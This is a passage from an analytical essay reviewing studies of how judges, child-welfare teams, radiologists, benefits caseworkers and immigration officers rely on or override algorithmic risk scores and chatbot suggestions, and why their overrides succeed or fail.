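Douglas County, also in Colorado, had introduced a similar tool earlier. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a randomised trial there in which only some teams could see the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that seeing it had modest effects. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families and no less likely to close low-risk reports, perhaps because they worried most about missing a child in danger.

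Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings from the trial, covering 207 reports. The teams with access were told to open the score only after they had discussed the family and reached an initial view. If the score matched their view, they took it as confirmation and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range useless. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained why they thought it was wrong and kept their decision.

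Many of their explanations were reasonable. They pointed out that the model didn't account for the current allegation, whether the caller was trustworthy, or whether the family was already getting help. Staff in the other Colorado trial had learned to look for the same omissions. However, some Douglas workers mistakenly expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, when the model didn't use those records. A team that dismisses a high score as the result of an old conviction is discounting the factors that did raise it.

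Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 they looked again at the child's cuts, whose cause nobody had established. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the family already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they decided to contact the colleagues handling that referral and propose a single investigation. Both teams returned to the new allegation after seeing the score, as Grimon and Mills would predict, but this was very rare.

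### Mornings with a score, afternoons without

A third study, Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), covers a large county in the western United States that launched a very similar tool in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to estimate the tool's effect. Vaithianathan also led the group that built the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial.

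Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families, and more likely to choose a less intrusive form when they did investigate. The effects were small. After all their adjustments, access lowered the chance of an investigation by 3.7 percentage points for families in the lowest risk category, with a standard error of 2.3.

Even these small effects are uncertain. The main regressions use either 6,845 or about 22,800 of the roughly 130,000 observations, each a child named in a report. Unreliable timestamps also prevented Haim and Vaithianathan from telling pre-launch morning and afternoon meetings apart, so they couldn't check whether the two had always differed. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of cases and afternoon teams 37 per cent, a gap in the opposite direction to the estimated effect. The adjustments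 have to account for that entire gap and still isolate the effect of the score.

### Did staff learn from the score?

Grimon and Mills divided the children into three equal groups by date to test whether seeing scores taught workers to judge risk better. The same workers handled families with and without scores, so if they had learned, they should also have improved on families without scores, and the benefit of access to scores should have shrunk over time. The benefit did not shrink, so Grimon and Mills found no evidence of learning.

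The test could easily have missed a general improvement, though. Each third has only about 1,140 children, so the margin of error on its estimate is probably around ±0.1 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect itself. Workers might also have become better at using the score, which would have increased the benefit of access and hidden any general improvement.

In the morning and afternoon study, the effects did shrink. Haim and Vaithianathan say the effects were concentrated in the first months, although they don't give separate estimates for each period. Staff seemed to consult the score more often over the same months. The researchers suggest that workers may have learned from the score or started to disregard it, or that the model may have become less accurate.

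The first two explanations have opposite implications for training, but both would narrow the gap between morning and afternoon decisions. Learning should have moved workers' afternoon decisions towards their morning ones, while losing interest should have moved their morning decisions back towards their afternoon ones. Either way, none of these studies shows officials getting better at working with a model through experience alone.

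### What could explain the different results

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Haim and Vaithianathan mainly measured whether decisions moved closer to the model's predictions. Eiermann and colleagues measured whether teams changed their minds, and found no relationship between scores and decisions. On either measure, the trial with hospital records would have looked like a failure, since teams with the score investigated no more high-risk children than teams without it. If a score helps by directing attention, the benefit may appear only in the children's outcomes.

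When teams see the score may also matter. In Grimon and Mills's county, they saw it before deliberating, so it could still affect which questions they asked. Douglas County teams had already formed a view by the time they saw it, and mostly had only to agree or argue with it. Staff also seem to have understood the tool better in the first county, where workers had contributed to its design. In Douglas County, some admitted they hadn't read the training materials.

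Chance could also account for part of the difference. The main estimate in Grimon and Mills's trial is compatible with almost no reduction in harm, or with one twice as large as reported. To test the effect of timing, a county could randomize whether teams open the score before or after their discussion, then compare the children's later hospital visits.

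## How people misjudge the weight of their own information

An official who has noticed a relevant fact must still work out how far it should move the score. Some officials show over-reliance, which means following the model when their own information should prevail. Others show under-reliance, which means departing from the model when their information doesn't justify it. At least four errors can lead to these failures:

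| Error | What the official does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Gives the model the same weight whatever else they know | Over-reliance when they have a real private fact, under-reliance when they don't |
| Overconfidence | Treats their own information as stronger evidence than it is | Under-reliance |
| Neglect of the model | Treats the score as weaker evidence than it is | Under-reliance |
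| Ignoring overlap | Treats their own information and the score as independent when they share evidence | Either, depending on the case |

People who ignore overlap make the double-counting error described earlier. A judge who adjusts a score for a fact it already reflects relies on the score too little. But a judge who reads a long criminal record, sees a high score based on the same record, and treats the score as independent confirmation relies on it too much.

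These errors are easy to confuse because they can produce the same decision. Suppose a court detains anyone whose risk of missing a hearing is above 25 per cent. The average risk is 20 per cent, and one defendant has a score of 50 per cent. He has a steady job, which halves the odds of a missed hearing among people with his score. His odds fall from 1 to 0.5, so his risk is 33 per cent and the judge should still detain him. But a judge could wrongly put the risk at 20 per cent and release him for any of three reasons:

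- The judge is overconfident about the job and thinks it divides the odds by four.
- The judge neglects the model. The score implies odds four times the average, but the judge treats them as only twice the average. That gives a risk of 33 per cent before considering the job and 20 per cent after.
- The judge ignores overlap. Across all defendants, a steady job does divide the odds by four, but the score already reflects part of that effect.

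This one override doesn't show which error the judge made, and the errors have different remedies. A judge who neglects the model will also misjudge defendants about whom they know nothing extra, while a judge who misjudges only how much the job matters will follow the score in those cases. If the score didn't already reflect the job, a judge who ignores overlap would weigh the job correctly, but an overconfident judge would still give it too much weight.

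### The same weight in every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call the use of a fixed weight "naive advice weighting". The person's final answer is a weighted average:

final estimate = *w* × model's estimate + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

The weight on the model, *w*, stays the same from case to case. Averaging this way is sensible for someone who can't tell whose estimate is better, but it is a mistake for someone who has a good reason to depart from the model in only some cases.

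Suppose the model's estimate is 40, the person's is 60, and the person always answers 50. If the 60 rests on a real fact that the model lacks, the right answer is 60, and the person is off by 10 because they relied on the model too much. If the 60 is only noise, the right answer is 40, and the person is off by 10 because they relied on the model too little.

A different fixed weight doesn't solve the problem. If *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the person answers 45, which is wrong by 5 when their estimate is noise and by 15 when it is based on a real fact. If the two situations are equally common, the average error is still 10. So an agency that persuades its staff to trust the model more may reduce one error only by increasing the other.

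In a yes-or-no decision, the threshold determines which error causes harm. Suppose the figures are percentages and a court detains defendants above 45 per cent. A judge who always answers 50 will detain whether their own estimate is noise or reflects a real fact, and will be wrong when it is noise. If the threshold is 55 per cent, the same judge will release in both situations and will be wrong when the fact is real.

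Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether people give an algorithm's predictions a constant weight. In their online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's predictions. They were biased towards using a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used. This reduced prediction error by 25 per cent, even when participants couldn't see how the algorithm combined those inputs. Someone who knows the inputs can check whether the model already uses the information behind their disagreement. Agency staff, including some of the Douglas County workers, sometimes don't know what the inputs are.

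In a third experiment, error fell by 34 per cent when participants were encouraged to stop averaging and to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. In the example above, the person would start from 40 and ask how much difference it makes to know what the model doesn't. They would then adjust by either 20 or nothing, and ignore their own overall estimate of 60.

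Officials may not gain as much as these participants did. A judge has no list of private facts with known effects, and may have formed an overall impression of the defendant before seeing the score. Still, any official can ask what they know that the model doesn't.

### Radiologists with and without a model

To measure the other three errors, researchers need to know what a person would have concluded about the same case without the model. They can rarely learn this from court records, because a judge decides each case only once. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, 68 of whom assessed the same patients both with and without a model's predictions. The figures below come from the August 2026 version.

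The cases were chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Radiologists assessed them under four information conditions:

1. the X-ray alone;
2. the X-ray and the patient's clinical history;
3. the X-ray and the model's predictions;
4. the X-ray, the clinical history and the predictions.

The history included the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image, so only the radiologists had the history. For each possible condition, radiologists gave a probability on a sliding scale and, unless they had definitely ruled the condition out, recommended whether to treat or follow up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

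The model ranked patients by risk more accurately than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the model's by 18 per cent, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the model lacked, did help, bringing their probabilities 4 per cent closer to the specialists' answer. Most of the radiologists could have learned something from the model, but they didn't combine its predictions well with their own information.

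The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Predictions helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the model was unsure, and when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues compared these results with a Bayesian benchmark. This is an imaginary radiologist who knows how accurate both sources are and how much they overlap, and who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule. More information can't make such a person less accurate on average, so the harm from uncertain predictions shows that real radiologists fell short of the benchmark. To find out how, the researchers estimated the chance that the specialists would confirm a condition, given both the radiologist's unassisted probabilities and the model's. They then fitted this equation:

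log odds with the model = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the prediction + *d* × log odds without the model

Here *b* is the weight on the model's evidence and *d* is the weight on the radiologist's own evidence. In the benchmark, both weights are 1, and the likelihood ratio describes what the prediction adds for someone who has already seen the X-ray. A radiologist whose *b* is lower than *d* gives the model too little weight relative to their own information, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. A *d* above 1 would suggest overconfidence.

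In the best-fitting version of the equation, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, meaning that radiologists gave the model's information only about a quarter of its full weight and their own close to full weight. In this version they also ignored overlap, treating the prediction as if it came from a source unrelated to the X-ray.

Ignoring overlap can push someone in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and thinks the probability is 50 per cent, but the model's prediction is 30 per cent. Suppose also that, among X-rays that look this worrying to the radiologist, a prediction as low as 30 per cent is more common when the condition is absent. The radiologist should then lower their estimate. A radiologist who ignores overlap compares the prediction only with the usual 10 per cent, and so takes it as further evidence of disease. If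 they gave the prediction full weight, they would raise their estimate to 79 per cent. With *b* at 0.26, they would raise it only to 59 per cent.

Real radiologists showed this pattern. When the model's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their probabilities on average, whereas the benchmark would have lowered them. The example also suggests that neglecting the model limited the damage from ignoring overlap, so persuading these radiologists to trust the model more, without teaching them about overlap, could have made some of their decisions worse.

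The two errors together account for the lack of an average effect. The researchers sorted assessments by what would happen to someone who ignored overlap:

| Effect of ignoring overlap | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the specialists' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Moves the radiologist the right way, but possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
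| Moves the radiologist the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

Distance ranges from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.22 across the experiment. The large improvement in a quarter of the assessments roughly offset the smaller losses in the rest.

The evidence that radiologists neglect the model is stronger than the evidence for the exact weights. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis and compared only three versions of the equation. But in all three, *b* was between 0.25 and 0.53, well below *d*. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause, since offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

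The radiologists made the errors to different degrees, and 48 per cent did better on average with the predictions. Neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Martin (2026) found in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that radiologists gained more if they had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy.

Overconfidence may matter more in other jobs than in radiology. Moehring said in an interview with Krass (2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that overconfidence explained most of the under-reliance in a separate experiment with fact-checkers, whereas radiologists' under-reliance came almost entirely from neglecting the model. He suggested that radiologists learn how much to trust their own readings because they make so many. Bail judges also make many decisions, but they never find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released,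 so they may be more like the fact-checkers.

### What carries over to public officials

Radiologists in this experiment were in much the same position as a judge or a hotline screener. They could see everything the model used, as a judge can see the criminal record that a bail model uses, and they also had context the model lacked, as a screener does after speaking to a caller. The researchers controlled who saw what and had an answer for every case, so they could measure errors that are nearly impossible to isolate in court data.

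Those answers are also a weakness because they were the opinions of specialists who had seen the clinical history. Participants who had the history too may have agreed more with the specialists without being more accurate. The main results did hold under several other definitions of the right answer. The radiologists were also diagnosing an existing condition rather than predicting what someone would do, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. Officials often see a rank or a coloured label instead of a probability, which makes it even harder to judge how much weight to give the score.

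The experiment also shows a limit to Balakrishnan and colleagues' remedy. The radiologists knew that the model used only the X-ray, had seen 50 examples of its output and had passed a comprehension test, yet they still ignored the overlap between their own information and the model's. Knowing a model's inputs may be enough when the private information is a separate fact, such as a promotion that will increase sales of a product. But radiologists who know that the model used the X-ray still don't know how much of what they noticed in the image is already reflected in its prediction.

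### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Some public-service staff now get suggestions from language models, which may give an answer without a probability. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate such suggestions must be to help. Between May and July 2025, they recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the federal food assistance programme.

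A control group of caseworkers saw only the questions, while the others also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so they could set how accurate each caseworker's chatbot was.

| Suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
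| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The chatbot's suggestions helped caseworkers, but those with an accurate chatbot would have done better by copying all its answers. Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80 per cent of the time, then began to level off, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Even caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65 per cent of the hardest questions correctly.

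Caseworkers also accepted suggestions they should have rejected. The researchers looked at 35 questions for which at least some participants had seen a wrong suggestion. Without any suggestion, caseworkers got 38 per cent of these right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 per cent, while a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which most of the control group had answered correctly, reducing accuracy by about two thirds.

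This combination of over-reliance and under-reliance resembles the effect of giving the chatbot's suggestions a fixed weight. Multiple-choice answers cannot be averaged, so the equivalent of a fixed weight is agreeing with the chatbot at a steady rate. Caseworkers said they followed about 70 per cent of suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's accuracy. Someone who follows 70 per cent of suggestions at random will accept 70 per cent of the wrong ones and reject 30 per cent of the right ones. The caseworkers did somewhat better than that, but their perception of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its true accuracy (the correlation was 0.04).

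The test differs from an official's use of a risk score in several ways. These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide their cases. Each question had a correct answer in the rules, so caseworkers were drawing on their knowledge of policy, not on private facts about a client. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, though at work that would be the obvious way to check a doubtful suggestion. The questions were deliberately difficult, and only about half resembled the caseworkers' everyday work. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people struggle to tell good advice from bad than of how often they would make mistakes at work.

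### Is distrust of models the cause?

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement across various estimation and forecasting tasks. This suggests that a general distrust of models, a common explanation for under-reliance, is not enough to explain it. The best-known source for that explanation is *Algorithm aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore point out that others have cited this work as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general, when it tested only the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

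People also give too little weight to advice from other people. Soll, Palley and Rader describe this as an established result in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (2022), and say that people's estimates would be more accurate if they gave advice more weight. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 2026), people moved their forecasts 41 per cent of the way towards a personal AI's recommendation and 44 per cent of the way towards a human expert's. If distrust of machines were the main problem, the gap should have been much wider.

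People who most need advice may be the worst at using it. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked tournament chess players to evaluate positions, then let them revise their answers after seeing an adviser's. Good advice could have narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger players, but it didn't, partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation.

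Distrust doesn't explain the radiology results well either. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16 per cent of radiologists thought the model was inaccurate, and 13 per cent thought it unlikely to help in practice. More importantly, distrust can't explain why uncertain predictions did harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only error is to give the model too little weight will always benefit from seeing its predictions. Their judgement moves in the right direction but not far enough, so if their decision changes, it changes to the benchmark decision. Something else must have pushed the radiologists the wrong way, and ignoring overlap is the best explanation the researchers found.

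The caseworkers' behavior is harder to explain. Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of trust, which could well explain why they rejected correct suggestions on questions they found difficult. But general distrust should also have protected them from wrong suggestions. Instead, they gave up correct answers to easy questions, which suggests that the main problem was telling which suggestions to trust.

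Distrust may have more effect on whether people use a tool at all. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers in which use tended to decline. Distrust can also fade. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a model for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned the model's strengths, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully.

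Dietvorst and colleagues' narrower finding could still matter in court. Because of selective labels, judges are more likely to see the model's mistakes when it recommended release, so if seeing mistakes were the main cause of overrides, judges should mostly override those recommendations. But the judges that Angelova and colleagues studied were much more likely to override recommendations to detain. Some of these overrides may have been releases on money bail that the judges didn't intend, but even allowing for that, the pattern gives little support to the idea that they were mainly reacting to mistakes they had seen.

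## Overrides made for reasons other than information

An official can override a score without disagreeing with it. A judge may accept that a 20-year-old has a 40 per cent chance of reoffending and still choose probation, because she thinks people that age deserve a second chance. Officials may also follow a recommendation without having judged it correct. Another judge may think a defendant is safe to release but follow a recommendation to detain, because nobody will blame him for it. A busy officer may accept a recommendation without thinking about the case.

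Officials make these overrides because they have a different goal, want to avoid blame, or are following habit. None of these reasons is a mistake in weighing evidence, so teaching officials to weigh evidence better would probably do little to change their decisions.

### Leniency towards young defendants in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for drug, larceny and fraud offences. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the tool recommended an alternative punishment (diversion) for defendants who scored below a cut-off. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44 per cent of cases. They also diverted 16 per cent of the defendants whose scores were too high for the tool to recommend it. Prosecutors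 probably shaped many of these decisions, since most convictions came from guilty pleas.

The score depends heavily on age. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult adds only 9. Judges' departures from the recommendations, however, favored young defendants. Among defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23, whether or not diversion was recommended.

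Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the tool would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points, so discretion prevented most of the estimated increase.

Judges might have been lenient because they knew something about these defendants' risk. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score from criminal records and other data. If judges had been spotting risks that the official tool missed, their departures should have been related to this alternative score, but they weren't. However, the alternative score used only recorded facts, so it couldn't reflect anything a judge had learned only in court. The clearest evidence that judges had a different goal would be that they estimated the same risk as the model and still decided differently, but nobody asked Virginia's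 judges for their estimates.

The most plausible explanation is still that the judges had a different goal. American law has a long history of leniency towards the young, including separate juvenile courts. Virginia's judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people, which fits a concern for mercy. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) say only that the departures are "suggestive of alternative objectives".

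### Is leniency towards the young an error?

Sentencing is partly punishment for what someone has done, so risk isn't the only thing that matters. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* explains that youth can count in a defendant's favour, because young people are less culpable, and against them, because they are more likely to reoffend. A risk score includes only the likelihood of reoffending. A judge who doesn't know how much of the score comes from age may never weigh that risk against the defendant's lower culpability. In Virginia, the front page of the paperwork showed whether the tool recommended diversion, but the score itself was on later pages.

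Suppose a judge diverts a 22-year-old with a 45 per cent risk and jails a 40-year-old with a 35 per cent risk. This would be the wrong way round if the only aim were to reduce reoffending, but the judge may have a different threshold for each defendant. By the formula *b*/(*a* + *b*), a threshold above 45 per cent for the younger defendant means that the judge treats needless imprisonment as at least 0.82 times as bad as a wrongful release. A threshold below 35 per cent for the older one means at most 0.54 times as bad. Relative to the harm of a wrongful release, the judge is therefore treating needless imprisonment as at least one and a half times as bad for the younger defendant as for the older one. People can argue about that ratio, but they can't use data on reoffending to prove it wrong.

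Leniency towards young people still means that a court will prevent less crime with a given number of jail places, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and they think this leniency partly explains why. Another reason is that reoffending is hard to predict. Even their own score explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in it.

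They also suspect that earlier research, including research on bail, mistook this kind of leniency for poor prediction. That is a reasonable worry, but leniency can't explain all the evidence. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges did worse than the model even among defendants of similar age, and the law there did not allow judges to release young defendants out of mercy.

A different goal does not justify every systematic departure. Among Virginia defendants without a diversion recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, a disparity that no legitimate aim of sentencing requires.

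### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

Judges are much more likely to be blamed for releasing someone than for detaining them, because selective labels hide mistaken detentions. Albright builds this into a simple model of bail, in which the judge sets money bail if:

P(misconduct) × blame for misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

Here P(detention) is the chance that the defendant can't pay, and both costs fall on the judge. Suppose the blame is 10 units, detention costs 2 units, and half of defendants can't pay. The right-hand side is then 1, so the judge sets money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10 per cent. Suppose the legislature then recommends release without money bail. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, which cuts the blame to 5 units. The threshold rises to 20 per cent, and a defendant with a 15 per cent risk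 is released without money bail, although nobody has changed their estimate of that risk.

Before Kentucky's 2011 law, court officers could already tell judges a defendant's risk level. The law added a recommendation for defendants at low and moderate risk, which made it possible to test whether recommendations matter only because they convey predictions. If so, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions when the recommendation was added.

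They did change them. Relative to high-risk cases, lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent, an increase of about half. But this overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright therefore looked more closely at defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk:

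1. After the law, lenient decisions were 12.7 points more common just below the line than just above it. This gap combines the effects of the recommendation, the "moderate" label and a difference in earlier felony convictions.
2. Before the law, when there was no recommendation, the gap was 6.5 points.
3. Subtracting one from the other leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, compared with a base of 16 per cent.
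4. At the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides, the gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. This suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the rest lowers the estimate to between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

The recommendation therefore made lenient decisions about 30 to 40 per cent more common in these marginal cases. The 80 per cent figure is uncertain because it relies on less than three months of data from before the law.

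Another result is harder to explain by the information the tool gave judges. Albright looked separately at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to know that these defendants were low-risk, and they already made lenient decisions in 66 per cent of such cases. After the law, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results are stronger evidence against the information theory than for the blame theory. Judges had to give a reason for an override, and although a phrase like "flight risk" was enough, some may have found it easier not to override. Others may have accepted the legislature's view that fewer people should have to pay for their release.

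Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders gives the blame theory some further support. It could recommend allowing longer sentences but not shorter ones. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found that after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. The tool gave no probabilities, so judges could hardly have learned from it that these defendants were safer than they had thought. Several judges told the researchers that a low score helped justify a lenient sentence if the person later reoffended.

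Whether this kind of protection improves decisions depends on what judges would have done without it. If fear of blame had made them too strict, a lenient recommendation could correct this. Albright's results cover bail decisions but not what defendants did afterwards, so they don't show whether decisions in Kentucky improved. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright also reported that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

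### Judges facing re-election

The best way to tell whether fear of blame affects an official's decisions is to change the official's exposure to criticism without changing the model. Elections come close to doing this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares bail judges who were up for re-election with colleagues who were not. Just before the election, the judges facing voters became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. If they had learned to trust the model or to recognise dangerous defendants, the change should have lasted.

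Misconduct changed little, which Angelova and colleagues take as a sign that public scrutiny doesn't make judges use the model more effectively. That seems reasonable, but the study could easily have missed a small benefit. According to its online appendix, the model recommended detention in 20 per cent of cases. If judges detained 10 percentage points more of these defendants, they would jail an extra 2 per cent of all defendants. Even if a third of those would have committed misconduct, the overall rate would fall by only about 0.7 percentage points. Only 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election, and they handled roughly 900 cases a quarter, so chance could easily hide a change of that size.

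The study is therefore stronger evidence about the judges' motive than about its consequences. But jailing people because an election is near is hard to defend, since neither the risk a defendant poses nor the harm of being in jail depends on the date of the vote.

### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

Habit means following a recommendation routinely, without considering whether it suits the case. One sign of habit is that decisions change when a tool changes for reasons unrelated to the cases.

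US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made such a change on June 5, 2017. When its officers decide whether to detain or release immigrants, they use a tool that is supposed to assess how dangerous the immigrants are and how likely they are to abscond. Before the change, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. Afterwards, it could no longer recommend release, referred far fewer cases, and recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

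*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compared decisions just before and after the change. Releases fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent. The people coming before officers are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous overnight. If officers had been judging each case for themselves, we would expect them to override the tool's detention recommendations much more often after the change, to keep releasing the same kinds of people, but they did so only slightly more often.

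This looks like habit, but there are other possible explanations. Supervisors became more likely to overrule ICE officers who released someone against the tool's recommendation. Officers may have thought about a case, concluded that release was right and decided it wasn't worth trying. Hausman suggests that their lack of independence may explain why they deferred to the tool so much more than judges do. The agency also changed how the tool scored flight risk, and Hausman couldn't separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations.

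Officers' preferences probably mattered too. Before the change, they overrode well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. Officers who followed the tool purely out of habit would have accepted both. *The Human Factor*, a study of the same tool, points to ICE agents' political preferences and the agency's enforcement priorities as influences on detention decisions. To isolate habit, a study would need to show that officers accept recommendations in either direction without examining the case, even when nobody will penalise them for disagreeing.

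Following a reliable model out of habit saves time and may produce better decisions than careful but mistaken overrides. The danger is that nobody will notice when the model's recommendations stop reflecting risk. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) argues that political preferences drove the ICE tool's recommendations all along. If so, officers who followed the tool were carrying out a detention policy, even if they thought they were acting on a prediction. Hausman's results don't show how many of the additional people detained would have absconded or committed a crime, but the agency didn't need any new evidence about them to bring about their detention.

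### Reading override rates

Override rates vary enormously between these settings:

| Setting | Overrides of lenient recommendations | Overrides of strict recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing | 56% | 16% |
| Bail judges in the election study | 12% | 67% |
| ICE before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost none |

For Virginia, the strict column covers defendants who received no diversion recommendation, since the guidelines then called for jail or prison.

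These rates mainly show how strict officials are compared with whoever set the tool's threshold. Virginia's judges were stricter than the tool, while the bail judges were more lenient. Neither pattern shows who was better at recognising risk. According to Albright, a threshold of 4 points instead of 14 in Kentucky would have matched the rate at which judges were already granting lenient bail. With that threshold, the same decisions would have produced a much lower override rate.

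Judges within a state differ just as widely. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that Virginia's strictest judges diverted around 20 per cent of low-risk offenders, while more lenient judges diverted nearly 70 per cent. A judge who wanted to divert everybody would follow every diversion recommendation, regardless of what was in the file.

An average override rate can also hide a change of motive. Over the whole period of the election study, judges who faced re-election and judges who did not each overrode 23 per cent of recommendations, even though those facing re-election became much more willing to detain just before the vote.

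Some departures from a model's recommendation never appear in override figures. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, most of them in Virginia. Officers there can formally override a recommendation by giving the court a written reason, but they can also influence the recommendation through how they fill in the form. The state's bail tool asks whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer said he cared whether the person was really working, not whether they had the tax paperwork to prove it. If that judgement changes the score enough to change the recommendation, and the judge follows it, the records will show no override.

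A low override rate can therefore come from good judgement, fear, habit or a generous reading of the form, and a high one from useful private information or a disagreement about how strict to be. In the earlier bail study, the more accurate judges overrode the model at least as often as the others. An agency that must prove people oversee its model can't do so just by counting overrides.

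## Why experience alone teaches slowly

Officials who override a model for good reasons still have to find out whether their overrides work. They need to learn how accurate the model is, how accurate they are, and in which kinds of cases they do better than the model. The last is the hardest to learn because it requires separate evidence for each kind of case. A judge might correctly conclude that the model is better overall and still not know whether to trust it about homeless defendants.

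There is little evidence so far that people learn all this through practice. The Colorado trial found no sign of learning, the effects of a similar tool faded in another county for reasons nobody could identify, and neither the bail study nor the radiology experiment found that experienced people did reliably better. Each of these studies could have missed a slow improvement, and there are good reasons to expect any improvement to be slow.

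### Two conditions for expertise

Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, known for studying how skilled professionals decide, largely agreed on when an expert's intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they wrote that the environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the second condition as exposure to "immediate, accurate feedback", and add that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

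A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but the right moves reliably improve their chances. Bail and child protection meet the first condition, regularity, to some extent, since models find patterns in the records. Those patterns can be weak, as they were for reoffending in Virginia.

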